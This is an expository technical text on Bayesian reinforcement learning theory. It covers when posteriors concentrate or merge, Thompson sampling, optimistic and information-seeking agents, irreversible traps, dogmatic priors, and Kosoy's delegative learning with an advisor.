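The operator's machine kept breaking down in the same way, and the experimenter could repeat any test, but in some environments the same situation never occurs twice. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation never returns to an earlier point because everything already said can affect what comes next.

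We drop states for such environments and let each candidate's probabilities depend on the whole history. The best-known agent in this setting is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its candidates are all the environments that a computer program can describe, and it gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its posterior. AIXI's list of candidates is infinite, but the lists below are finite except where noted.

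When no state recurs, the evidence depends on how much the candidates disagree in total along the agent's path, so counting informative visits doesn't measure it. Two candidates may differ at every step and still be impossible to tell apart if the differences shrink fast enough.

### Adding up the disagreement

Let $\rho_t$ be the affinity of the truth and a rival at step $t$, given the actual history and the action the agent has just chosen. Call $1-\rho_t$ the *disagreement* at that step. It is 0 if the two candidates give the next observation the same probabilities and 1 if no observation is possible under both. (It equals half the squared *Hellinger distance*, one of the measures that Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, use to compare forecasters.)

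The affinity supermartingale $M_t$ for decision processes, which is the square root of the rival's odds divided by the product of the affinities so far, never relied on states. Under any policy, it converges to a finite limit with probability one. Since $\rho \le e^{-(1-\rho)}$, the product in the denominator is at most $e^{-\sum(1-\rho_k)}$. If the total disagreement is infinite, the product goes to zero, and the rival's odds have to go to zero with it for $M_t$ to stay finite. Therefore, with probability one,

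$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\rho_t) = \infty \quad\text{implies}\quad R_t(\nu) \to 0.$$

Ville's inequality turns this into a bound for finite times. The probability that the total disagreement reaches $B$ and the rival's odds are at least $c$ at that point or later is at most $e^{-B}\sqrt{R_0/c}$. If the odds start even, a total of $\ln 100 + \frac12\ln 99$, about 6.9, ensures with probability at least 99 per cent that the rival's posterior probability stays below 1 per cent from then on. Each draw from the three-card decks adds 0.057, so the player needs 121 draws. The earlier bound gave 118 because it kept the product of affinities instead of the simpler exponential.

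#### The converse

If the total disagreement is finite, the rival survives unless a revealing observation rules it out. Let $r_t$ be the likelihood ratio $\nu/\mu$ of the observation at step $t$. Under the truth, $\sqrt{r_t}$ has average $\rho_t$, and the average of $(1-\sqrt{r_t})^2$ is at most $2(1-\rho_t)$. When the disagreements have a finite sum, the terms $\sqrt{r_t}-1$ have finite total drift and variance. A martingale with finite total variance converges, so the sum of these terms converges, and so does the sum of their squares. The product of the $\sqrt{r_t}$ then converges to a positive number if no factor is zero.

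Shizuo Kakutani proved this in 1948 for independent observations. His theorem requires the two candidates to agree, at each step, about which outcomes are possible. The total disagreement then doesn't depend on what happens, so "there is no middle ground" (*Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns*, 2024): either the rival's odds go to zero with probability one, or they stay positive with probability one.

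Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev extended the result to observations that depend on the past. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (Avraham-Re'em, 2021) states their theorem under *local absolute continuity*, which here means that every finite history possible in the true environment is also possible under the rival. No revealing observation can then occur, and with probability one, the rival's odds stay positive exactly when the total disagreement is finite.

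With dependent observations, the total disagreement can be finite in some runs and infinite in others, because it depends on the agent's actions. For example, when good-B is true, the operator who follows the most likely candidate gives up on method B for good in a quarter of runs. No later step adds any disagreement, so the total stays finite and bad-B is never ruled out. In the other runs, the operator keeps using B and the total is infinite.

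The seller with two linear demand curves gets stuck differently. Every customer adds some disagreement, but the total is finite in runs that converge to the confounding belief.

Avraham-Re'em shows that the all-or-nothing rule holds for a large class of Markov chains whose transition probabilities change over time. The class includes chains that can get from any state to any other within some fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed positive probability. In these chains, every state comes up often enough that one can sum the differences over all transitions without tracking the path. How far the rule extends to Markov chains in general was still an open question in 2021.

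#### Why the KL divergence can mislead

The KL divergence is at least twice the disagreement, so an infinite total disagreement implies an infinite total divergence. But the total divergence can also be infinite when the total disagreement is finite. Suppose that at each step $t \ge 2$ an alarm sounds with probability $1/t^2$ in the true environment and $e^{-t^2}$ under the rival. An alarm at step $t$ would provide about $t^2$ nats of evidence against the rival and occurs with probability $1/t^2$, so the divergence per step approaches 1 nat and the expected total evidence grows without limit.

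But the probability that the alarm never sounds is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac1{t^2}\Big) = \frac12.$$

In half of all runs, the agent hears nothing, and the rival's odds rise to almost twice their starting value and stay there. The disagreement at step $t$ is about $1/(2t^2)$, so its sum over all steps is finite, and the criterion correctly implies that the rival survives. When the likelihood ratios have fixed upper and lower bounds, as they do for the cards, the two totals are either both finite or both infinite.

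### A coin that becomes fair

A pair of coins shows how slowly a difference can fade and still be enough. The true environment is a sequence of fair coin tosses. In the first version, the rival predicts heads on toss $t$ with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2(t+1)},$$

that is, 3/4 on the first toss, 2/3 on the second, 5/8 on the third, and so on. The disagreement on toss $t$ is about $1/(8t^2)$, and the total over all tosses is only 0.084.

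Each head multiplies the rival's odds by $1+\frac{1}{t+1}$ and each tail by $1-\frac1{t+1}$. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the average fall in the log odds is $-\frac12\ln\big(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\big)$. Over the infinite sequence, these falls add up to $\frac12\ln 2$, about 0.35 nats, which is as much evidence as one and a half draws from the three-card deck.

The posterior moves around at first and then settles at a value strictly between zero and one. If the agent starts with even odds, the average odds in favour of the truth rise from 1 to 2 over the whole sequence. By Doob's maximal inequality, the chance that the odds ever reach 99 to 1 is at most 2/99. Applying the same inequality to the square of the odds lowers this bound to less than one in a thousand.

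In the second version, the rival's bias fades more slowly, with $\sqrt{t+1}$ in place of $t+1$. The disagreement on toss $t$ is about $1/(8t)$. These terms sum to infinity, so the rival's odds go to zero with probability one. The average evidence after $T$ tosses is exactly $\frac12\ln(T+1)$ nats.

| Tosses | Average evidence if the bias fades like $1/t$ (nats) | If it fades like $1/\sqrt t$ (nats) |
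| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 2.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 4.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 6.91 |

The posterior now concentrates, but extremely slowly. After 9,800 tosses, the average log odds correspond to 99 to 1, but the rival is still ahead in roughly one run in fifteen. By a normal approximation, an agent needs about $10^{16}$ tosses to be 99 per cent sure of having reached 99 to 1.

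### Right predictions from a split posterior

In the first version, the agent never learns which candidate is true, but its predictions soon become accurate. By toss 1,000, the rival gives heads a probability of 0.5005, while the correct value is 0.5. An agent that still gives each candidate a probability of 1/2 predicts heads with probability 0.50025.

This happens whenever a rival survives. The rival's contribution to the prediction error is its posterior probability times the difference between its prediction and the true one. Because the rival's total disagreement is finite, that difference shrinks to zero even though the posterior probability doesn't.

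The error may still be large as a ratio, which would matter to an agent that has to prepare for a rare disaster. Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives an example in which a 1 has probability $\frac12t^{-3}$ at step $t$ under the truth and $\frac12t^{-2}$ under the rival. With probability 0.45, the agent sees only zeros forever. In that case, if it started with even odds, the rival's posterior settles at 0.44. At step 1,000 the agent's probability for a 1 is about two in ten million. The error is tiny, but the agent's probability is more than 400 times the true one, and the factor keeps growing.

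#### The total error over the whole future

As in the first section, the expected total prediction error over the whole future is at most $\ln(1/w_0(\mu))$ nats. This limit holds whether or not situations recur, and even if the candidates can't be told apart. Ray Solomonoff proved the first version in 1978, and Hutter extended it to sequences of arbitrary symbols and general measures of loss.

With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the limit is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, for the entire infinite future. A million candidates would only double it. Hutter derives several consequences:

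- The expected number of steps at which the predicted probability of a given outcome is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln(1/w_0(\mu))$. For 1,000 candidates and an error of 0.1, this is 691 steps.
- Suppose the agent has to guess each symbol, and someone who knew the truth would make 100 mistakes on average over some period. The agent then makes at most 60 more. If the informed forecaster would make 10,000 mistakes, the agent makes at most 533 more.

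The limit is much lower if the true environment is deterministic. When the agent guesses wrong, its mixture had assigned a probability of at most 1/2 to the symbol that came. The posterior probability of the true environment therefore at least doubles with each mistake. It starts at 1/1,000 and can't exceed 1, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes.

#### Merging of opinions

Solomonoff's and Hutter's bound concerns forecasts of the next observation. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about forecasts of the whole remaining future. It compares two forecasts by their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The event may involve infinitely many observations, such as "the machine never breaks down again". If every event with probability zero under the agent's mixture also has probability zero under the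 truth, then with probability one the distance between the mixture's forecast and the true one, both given the history so far, goes to zero.

The condition always holds when the true environment has positive prior probability. Two agents with the same candidates but different positive priors therefore come to agree about the future if they share a policy and see the same history. They may never agree about which candidate is true.

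*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies the theorem to the question of whether all ravens are black. No finite number of black ravens can prove that they all are. But if the true environment produces only black ravens, the probability the agent assigns to never seeing a raven of another color tends to one.

A version of this result also holds for each rival separately. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) takes it from earlier work by Hutter. With probability one, either the rival's odds go to zero or its forecasts of the whole future merge with those of the true environment. If the rival survives, the disagreement still to come shrinks to zero over time, so the two eventually assign nearly the same probability to every event.

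Theorems of this kind hold "with probability one", which allows exceptions without identifying them. Huttegger and colleagues study which individual sequences the theorems cover. They consider computable forecasters and *weak merging*, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's version of merging for forecasts of the next step. They use forecasts whose KL divergences have a finite sum to characterize the Martin-Löf random sequences, which are roughly those that pass every effective test for randomness.

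#### Only for the actions taken

Both results apply to an environment combined with the policy the agent actually follows. They guarantee good *on-policy* prediction, which means correct forecasts of what the agent's own behaviour will lead to. Neither theorem helps with *off-policy* prediction, which concerns the results of behaving differently.

Suppose there are 1,000 doors with a prize behind one of them, and the agent gives each door the same prior probability. It opens door 1, finds nothing, and opens the same door forever after. It had given probability 0.999 to the door being empty, an error of 0.001 nats, and every later prediction is perfect. Its total error therefore stays far below the bound of 6.9 nats, but its posterior for the true candidate stays at 1/999, so it never learns which of the other 999 doors has the prize.

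This is why total prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while acting well can take a number of steps proportional to the number of candidates.

### Which agents learn enough to act well

In this setting, no policy can guarantee concentration. Suppose the agent has two first actions, left and right. In the true environment, a light stays off after either one. Under one rival, the light comes on only after left, and under another, only after right. All three candidates agree about everything after the first step. If the agent goes left, it rules out the first rival but can never test the second, because the first step doesn't recur.

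But the missed test doesn't affect later rewards, so the usual goal is to act well from the present history onward, regardless of past losses. A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if the expected discounted reward it earns from its current history approaches the best possible from that history, whichever candidate is true. The convergence is *strong* if it happens with probability one, and *in mean* if the average shortfall goes to zero.

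An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward under its posterior, as AIXI does, generally fails this test. The patient seller in the earlier two-price example fails it, and under some priors such an agent never explores at all.

A positive result is available when rewards count equally up to a known final step $m$. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proves that the average reward per step of this Bayesian agent approaches the best possible in every candidate as $m$ grows, as long as any policy at all can achieve this. The proof takes one comparison. If some policy falls short of the best total reward in candidate $\nu$ by $\Delta_\nu$, the Bayesian agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most

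$$\frac{1}{w_0(\mu)}\sum_\nu w_0(\nu)\,\Delta_\nu,$$

because the agent's own shortfall, averaged over the prior, can't be larger than that policy's. With 1,000 equally likely candidates and a policy that loses at most 50 units of reward in each, the Bayesian agent loses at most 50,000. This is a lot, but a fixed loss becomes negligible per step over a long enough life.

#### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that an agent that draws candidates from its posterior is asymptotically optimal in mean, provided its finite or countably infinite list of candidates contains the true environment. The agent follows each drawn candidate's best policy until the remaining rewards make up only a small fraction of the discounted total, and then draws again. The permitted fraction shrinks to zero over time.

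Candidates that keep a positive posterior merge with the true environment under the agent's own policy. Since that policy has a positive chance of following any surviving candidate's best policy for a full stretch, the survivors must also nearly agree with the true environment under each other's best policies. The earlier inequalities for a sampling controller then hold approximately, so the best policy for a surviving candidate is nearly optimal in the true environment. Leike and colleagues point out that the posterior concentrates on environments indistinguishable from the true one, and in general not on the true one itself.

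The convergence isn't strong. If bad-B is true in the repair example, an operator who samples never stops returning to the worse policy for whole stretches, although the probability of being in such a stretch goes to zero. Leike and colleagues prove this with an infinite list of candidates, in which a better route might open up after any given step, so the agent has to keep checking for it.

(Cohen and colleagues describe this agent as *weakly* asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall over time goes to zero with probability one. Leike and colleagues left that question open.)

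They also show that the agent's total undiscounted loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, if the true environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions. Neither result comes with a rate.

An agent can lose more reward by learning to act well than by not learning. In another of their examples, there are $n$ candidates and $n+1$ slot machines. The first machine always pays $1-\varepsilon$. Under each candidate, a different one of the other machines pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With 1,000 candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that stays with the first machine for 1,000 steps loses 10 units compared with an agent that knows the true environment. An agent that samples candidates tries about half the machines before it finds the one that pays 1, and loses about 500 units.

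#### Optimism

Sunehag and Hutter's agent picks the candidate environment that offers the highest attainable reward and follows the best policy for it. They first assume finitely many candidates, all deterministic. In that case, the agent keeps its choice until an observation contradicts it, then drops every contradicted candidate and chooses again.

With finitely many candidates, the contradictions must eventually stop. From then on, the chosen candidate correctly predicts the reward the agent gets. That reward is at least as high as the best attainable reward in the true environment, because the agent could also have chosen the true environment. The agent is therefore exactly optimal from some finite time on, even if its chosen candidate is false.

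They also bound the number of steps at which the agent's policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. For $N$ candidates, discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

$$N\,\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For three candidates, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 69 steps. For the same values, the bound by Lattimore and colleagues for stochastic environments was in the billions. Much of the difference is due to noise, because a single wrong prediction rules out a deterministic candidate.

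In a stochastic environment, observations may never conclusively rule out a false candidate. The agent therefore permanently drops any candidate whose likelihood falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest candidate's likelihood. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a given false candidate's likelihood ever exceeds $1/z$ times the true candidate's is at most $z$, so the agent keeps the true candidate with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$. With 1,000 candidates, a threshold of about one in 100,000 limits the risk of dropping the true one to 1 per cent. If the agent keeps the true candidate, its policy eventually comes within any given $\varepsilon$ of the best and stays there. Unlike in the deterministic case, the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

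#### Seeking information

Cohen and colleagues were the first to show that an agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic policy can do this. An agent has to keep exploring forever, and if it does so deterministically, its policy is clearly worse than the best one at infinitely many steps. A randomized policy can let the probability of exploring go to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

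Their agent is called Inq, for "inquisitive". Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior. It also considers *expeditions*, plans of $m$ steps that maximize the expected information gain about which candidate is true. At each step, it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

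where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq also considers expeditions that would have started some steps ago, so that it has a chance of completing each one.

If the expected information gain from some expedition stayed substantial, Inq would keep taking that expedition with substantial probability, and its total expected gain would eventually exceed the entropy of its prior, which is impossible. So the expected gain from every expedition falls to zero. The agent's predictions then become correct off-policy, meaning for every possible course of action, over any fixed number of steps. The action that looks best to the agent is then nearly the best, and the probability of exploring has also faded.

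The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the candidates, that the prior has finite entropy (which is always true for a finite list) and that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted. Discounting by a constant factor satisfies the last condition.

The agents differ in what they learn. Leike and colleagues note that in some classes of environments, Thompson sampling doesn't lead the agent to predict correctly what would happen under policies it isn't following. In the earlier example, an operator who acted like Inq would inspect the machine, but one who used Thompson sampling never would.

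Inq also avoids the long bad stretches of Thompson sampling, because it decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. Cohen and colleagues explain that if it committed in advance, the value of its policy would drop sharply infinitely often. However, deciding at every step also means that Inq rarely finishes long expeditions. The chance of taking the next step of a given 20-step expedition is at most 1 in 8,400, and the agent has to make that choice 20 times in a row, unless its other plans happen to call for the same actions. In the corridor with 20 rooms, Inq could take an extremely long time to find out whether there is a reward at the far end.

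## Worlds where the informative action may be irreversible

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count past losses, so an agent can meet that standard even after permanently reducing the reward it can get. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that asymptotically optimal agents have to "try everything", and that they eventually either destroy themselves or lose the ability to do so. If an action can do permanent damage, the agent has to decide whether to take that risk before it knows which environment is true.

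### A button that works only once

An agent can wait or press a button. Waiting gives a reward of 0.4 per step. Pressing permanently moves the agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step in the good world and 0 in the bad world. Let $q$ be the probability the agent assigns to the good world.

Pressing gives an expected reward of $q$ per step, so an agent that maximizes expected reward presses at once if $q$ exceeds 0.4 and never presses if $q$ is lower. The discount factor makes no difference, because both reward streams last forever. Waiting gives the same reward in both worlds, so it provides no information. An agent that starts at $q = 0.3$ therefore stays there, and if the good world is true it loses 0.6 per step forever. An agent that starts at $q = 0.41$ presses, even though it thinks ruin is more likely than not.

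Now suppose the button is an ordinary slot machine that pays 1 or 0 for one step and leaves the agent where it was. One try settles the question and costs at most 0.4 in total. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, trying is worthwhile whenever

$$q > \frac{0.4(1-\gamma)}{1-0.4\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ this threshold is about 1 in 150, and it goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. With the irreversible button it stays at 0.4. Pressing is just as informative, but the agent can no longer act on what it learns. If the agent could find out which world it is in without pressing, its expected reward at $q = 0.3$ would rise from 0.4 to 0.58 per step.

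#### No policy does well in both worlds

The failure isn't specific to Bayesian agents. Until an agent presses, it sees the same history in both worlds, whatever its policy. Let $x$ be the average share of its discounted lifetime that comes after the press, which is therefore the same in both worlds. Relative to the best policy for each world, the agent loses $0.6(1-x)$ per step in the good world and $0.4x$ in the bad one. Both losses equal 0.24 at $x = 0.6$, and any other $x$ makes one of them larger. So every policy loses at least 0.24 per step in at least one of the worlds, however patient the agent is. An agent can keep both losses at 0.24 by pressing on the first step with probability 0.6 and otherwise never pressing.

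In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a version without a safe option. One of two actions keeps giving a reward of 1 and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever, and the candidate environments differ in which action is which. Kosoy calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces a loss that grows in proportion to time. The usual measure of this loss is *regret*, the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's.

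The methods that kept earlier agents from settling too soon are dangerous here. An agent that explores by pressing with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$ has a 99.9 per cent chance of having pressed by step 1,000. An agent that uses Thompson sampling also presses eventually, even in the bad world. If it gives the good world a probability of 0.1, it draws that world once in ten draws on average and then presses, and waiting never lowers that probability.

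Most of the theory avoids the problem by assumption. As Kosoy explains, regret bounds usually require either that the environment has no traps or that time is divided into episodes. In the episodic case, either the agent gets a fresh start after each episode or regret is measured taking past mistakes as given. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that if past mistakes are taken as given, an agent that has entered a state of permanent low reward counts as successful, since no action can do better from there.

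### A prior that rules out experiments

In the button example, modest pessimism was enough to stop the agent from ever experimenting. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a suitable prior can keep a Bayesian agent following almost any policy in this way. They call such a prior the *dogmatic prior*, because fear of punishment makes the agent conform to an arbitrary "ideology".

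The version in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* suits a finite list. Choose a deterministic policy $\pi$ and a small $\varepsilon > 0$, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Give every candidate $\nu$ a twin that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the twin pays 0 forever. Then split the prior weight $w(\nu)$ between them:

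$$\text{candidate: } \varepsilon\,w(\nu), \qquad \text{twin: } (1-\varepsilon)\,w(\nu).$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the candidate and its twin give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them never move. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it expects nothing from the twins, and the original candidates can't pay more than 1 per step. Departing is therefore worth at most

$$\varepsilon \cdot 1 + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \varepsilon.$$

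If the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ per step from following $\pi$, following it is the only optimal choice. The button example with $q = 0.3$ is the smallest case, where $\pi$ is the policy of waiting, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, and the bad world is the good world's twin.

The agent can still learn from evidence that arrives under $\pi$, which shifts the odds between different pairs and may rule out every pair except that of the true candidate and its twin. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the posterior probability of the true candidate then stops at 0.01, so the agent remains 99 per cent sure of a threat that doesn't exist, even though all its predictions about its own future are correct.

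#### Conditions

Leike and Hutter prove the result for AIXI, using one punishing environment instead of many twins. This environment behaves like the agent's whole original mixture until the agent first departs from $\pi$, and its weight is $1/\varepsilon$ times the mixture's. The policy $\pi$ must be computable so that AIXI's candidates include the punishing environment.

The theorem also requires the expected future reward from following $\pi$ to stay above $\varepsilon$. Once it falls to $\varepsilon$ or below, the agent has little to lose and may deviate from $\pi$. The agent must also care about future reward. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can hold the agent to a score of 1/3, worse than the 1/2 it would get by guessing at random. But an agent that cares only about the next step predicts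 well, because the threat of losing later reward doesn't affect its choices.

The list must also contain the punishing candidates. Leike and Hutter name one class that is immune, provided that the agent looks further and further ahead. It consists of decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so none of them can punish it forever.

#### What this means for claims of optimality

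By definition, a Bayesian agent earns the highest possible reward on average over its prior. This guarantee is weak because, as Leike and Hutter show, for any reference prior there is another prior whose optimal agent scores almost as badly as possible under the reference prior. The dogmatic prior with a very bad policy as $\pi$ is such a prior.

We can also keep the agent fixed and change the weights on the environments used to score it. Suppose we add an environment in which the agent's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If this environment has weight $1-\varepsilon$, the agent scores at most $\varepsilon$, while any policy that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. Under some prior, even a policy of doing nothing is nearly optimal.

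*Pareto optimality* doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every candidate environment and better in at least one. Pressing the button and waiting forever are both Pareto optimal, since each is best in one of the worlds. If the candidates are all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal. For any other policy, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's choice where the two first differ, and 0 forever after the other choice, so the other policy does worse there.

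Leike and Hutter concede that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but find no satisfactory way to exclude them. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to describe environments. One could require that language to be easy to translate to and from a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference language. Also, a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lengthens the description of an ordinary environment by at most seven bits.

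The dogmatic prior does little harm to prediction. It gives the true environment at least $\varepsilon$ times its old weight, so with $\varepsilon = 1/100$ the limit on the agent's total prediction error over the infinite future rises by at most $\ln 100$, which is about 4.6 nats or seven bits. The loss of reward has no such limit, because the agent may forgo almost all the available reward at every step.

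*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to overcome a bad prior. This works if the trap predicted by the prior does not exist. If it does exist, exploration leads the agent into it, and the agent's data before exploring are identical in both cases. Leike and Hutter note that one such exploring agent must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

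### Delegating to an advisor

The agent can escape this dilemma only with information from another source. In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand a single decision to an advisor, then observe the advisor's action and the next state.

The $N$ candidates have equal prior probability, and all share the same finite sets of states and actions and the same known rewards. Each candidate specifies the transition rule and how the advisor would behave if that rule were true. The advisor's choice is therefore evidence about the environment, like that of the expert who knew which box held the prize.

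Kosoy requires the advisor to be *$\epsilon$-sane* under every candidate, which means two things in every state:

- the advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap;
- it takes some action that is optimal for the long run with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

The advisor may otherwise perform badly. If every action is safe, an advisor that chooses at random can qualify, so an agent that always delegated to it might lose a fixed amount per step forever.

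#### The algorithm

The agent is a cautious version of Thompson sampling. It uses a threshold $\eta$ for discarding candidates and an episode length $T$.

1. At the start of each episode, draw a candidate from the current belief and find a policy that is optimal for it. Use only actions that the advisor would take with probability above $\epsilon$ under that candidate.
2. At each step, check the intended action against every remaining candidate. If all of them give the advisor a positive probability of taking it in this state, take it. If any gives zero, delegate.
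3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. Discard every candidate whose probability is below $\eta$.
5. If this removes the candidate drawn for the episode, take any action that the advisor might take under all the remaining candidates until the episode ends. Delegate whenever there is no such action.

A sane advisor never takes an action that leads to a trap, so every action that passes the check is safe as long as the true candidate is still on the list.

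Suppose the agent in the button example starts with even odds on the two worlds and $\eta = 0.01$. The advisor never presses in the bad world, and presses with probability 0.2 each time the agent asks in the good one. When the agent draws the bad world, it waits, which is safe in both worlds. When it draws the good world, it intends to press, but it delegates to the advisor because the advisor would never press in the bad world.

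If the advisor presses, the good world must be true, and the agent collects 1 per step from then on. If the advisor waits, the odds of the good world fall by a fifth. After 21 delegations in which the advisor waits, the good world's probability drops below 0.01, and the agent discards that world and waits forever.

In the bad world the agent loses nothing by this. In the good world the advisor presses after about five delegations on average, and the chance that it waits all 21 times is $0.8^{21}$, or 0.9 per cent. A patient agent therefore loses about 0.006 per step on average in the good world. Without an advisor, every policy loses at least 0.24 in one world or the other.

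#### The information budget

Why doesn't the agent have to keep asking? Consider a delegation in step 2. Under the candidate that the agent has drawn, the advisor takes the intended action with probability above $\epsilon$. Under at least one other candidate, it never does. Both candidates have a probability of at least $\eta$, since the agent would otherwise have discarded them. So whether the advisor takes that action says something about which candidate is true. Kosoy proves that the expected information gain from each delegation, including those in step 5, is at least

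$$\eta \ln\!\big(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\big),$$

which is roughly $\eta\epsilon/e$ for small $\epsilon$. (The formula assumes that $\epsilon$ is less than one divided by the number of actions.)

The entropy of the prior, here $\ln N$, again limits the total expected gain, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$. For a fixed $\eta$, this bound doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life.

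For the button, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, this bound is 880, while the average over the two worlds is 13. The first delegation yields 0.075 nats, nearly a hundred times the guaranteed minimum.

Discarding candidates complicates the argument, because the agent's belief is then no longer an exact posterior. Kosoy first analyses an imaginary setting in which a signal reveals the true candidate as soon as its probability falls below $\eta$. Until the signal arrives, discarding the improbable candidates is a correct Bayesian update, so the budget applies exactly. The two settings differ only if the agent would have discarded the true candidate, which happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$ on average over the candidates. Ville's inequality gives almost the same bound, $\eta(N-1)/(1-\eta)$, for each candidate separately.

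### The regret bound

Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1, so that it measures the average loss per step. Let $A$ be the number of actions, $C$ an unspecified constant and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the agent's effective planning horizon in steps. For a discount factor $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret averaged over the $N$ candidates is at most

$$C\left(\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{\eta H}} + \Big(A + \frac1\epsilon\Big)\frac{T\ln N}{\eta^2 H}\right).$$

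The quantity $\bar t$ measures how much the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake, for example by taking a detour on the way back to a good state.

| Term | Source of the loss | Effect of the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\eta N$ | The agent discards the true candidate and may then enter a trap | Smaller with a lower $\eta$ |
| $\bar t/T$ | An episode ends in a worse state than the best policy would have reached | Smaller with longer episodes |
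| Square root | The agent follows the policy of a wrong candidate while it learns | Larger with a lower $\eta$ or longer episodes |
| Last term | The agent delegates, and the advisor may act suboptimally | Larger with a lower $\eta$, longer episodes or a smaller $\epsilon$ |

A low $\eta$ makes the agent safer but slower to stop asking. Kosoy balances the terms by letting $\eta$ shrink like $H^{-1/4}$ and $T$ grow like $H^{1/4}$. The regret in every candidate is then at most

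$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N\,\big(A + \tfrac1\epsilon\big)(\bar t+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}.$$

When the agent can delegate decisions to an advisor, its regret goes to zero as it becomes more patient, which is impossible without the advisor. Making the planning horizon 16 times longer halves the bound on regret and roughly doubles the number of delegations, so the agent delegates a smaller share of its decisions.

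The rate is slow. With ten candidates, four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar t = 10$, the bound falls below 1 only for horizons above about 350 million steps, even if $C$ is 1. The agent also has to fix $\eta$ and $T$ in advance for a particular discount factor.

Kosoy's bound depends on the number of candidates rather than directly on the number of states, because the agent can learn about many states from one observation. Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but the theorem contains no such term. However, $\bar t$ may be larger in a large environment.

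### Can an advisor be this good?

The two conditions for sanity together require the advisor to know things the agent doesn't. In the button example, the advisor must sometimes press the button in the good world and never in the bad one. An advisor as ignorant as the agent would behave the same way in both worlds, so it would violate one of the conditions.

Kosoy answers that nobody can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that somebody has this knowledge for any task people can already do. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so letting the agent consult a person is easier than putting it into a prior by hand. This is convincing for surgery or operating an expensive machine, two of Kosoy's examples, but less so for tasks that nobody yet knows how to do safely.

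The advisor also has to be sane in every state, including states it would never have reached on its own. A person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when a machine hands them control halfway through a plan they don't understand. One possible remedy is for the advisor to write down its reasoning before acting on a complicated plan, and for the environment to include that record. The agent could then carry out such a plan only after writing an explanation that the advisor might have written. But a one-sided explanation might still mislead the advisor.

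A third weakness is that the check in step 2 only tests whether a probability is zero. Suppose that in the bad world the advisor would press by mistake once in a billion times, and the candidates include this fact. Both candidates now give pressing a positive probability, so the check allows it. The agent never delegates, and it presses the first time it draws the good world, so it is certain to ruin itself if it is in the bad world. Requiring a minimum probability instead of just a positive one would fix this example, although each delegation would still carry the small risk that the advisor presses by mistake.

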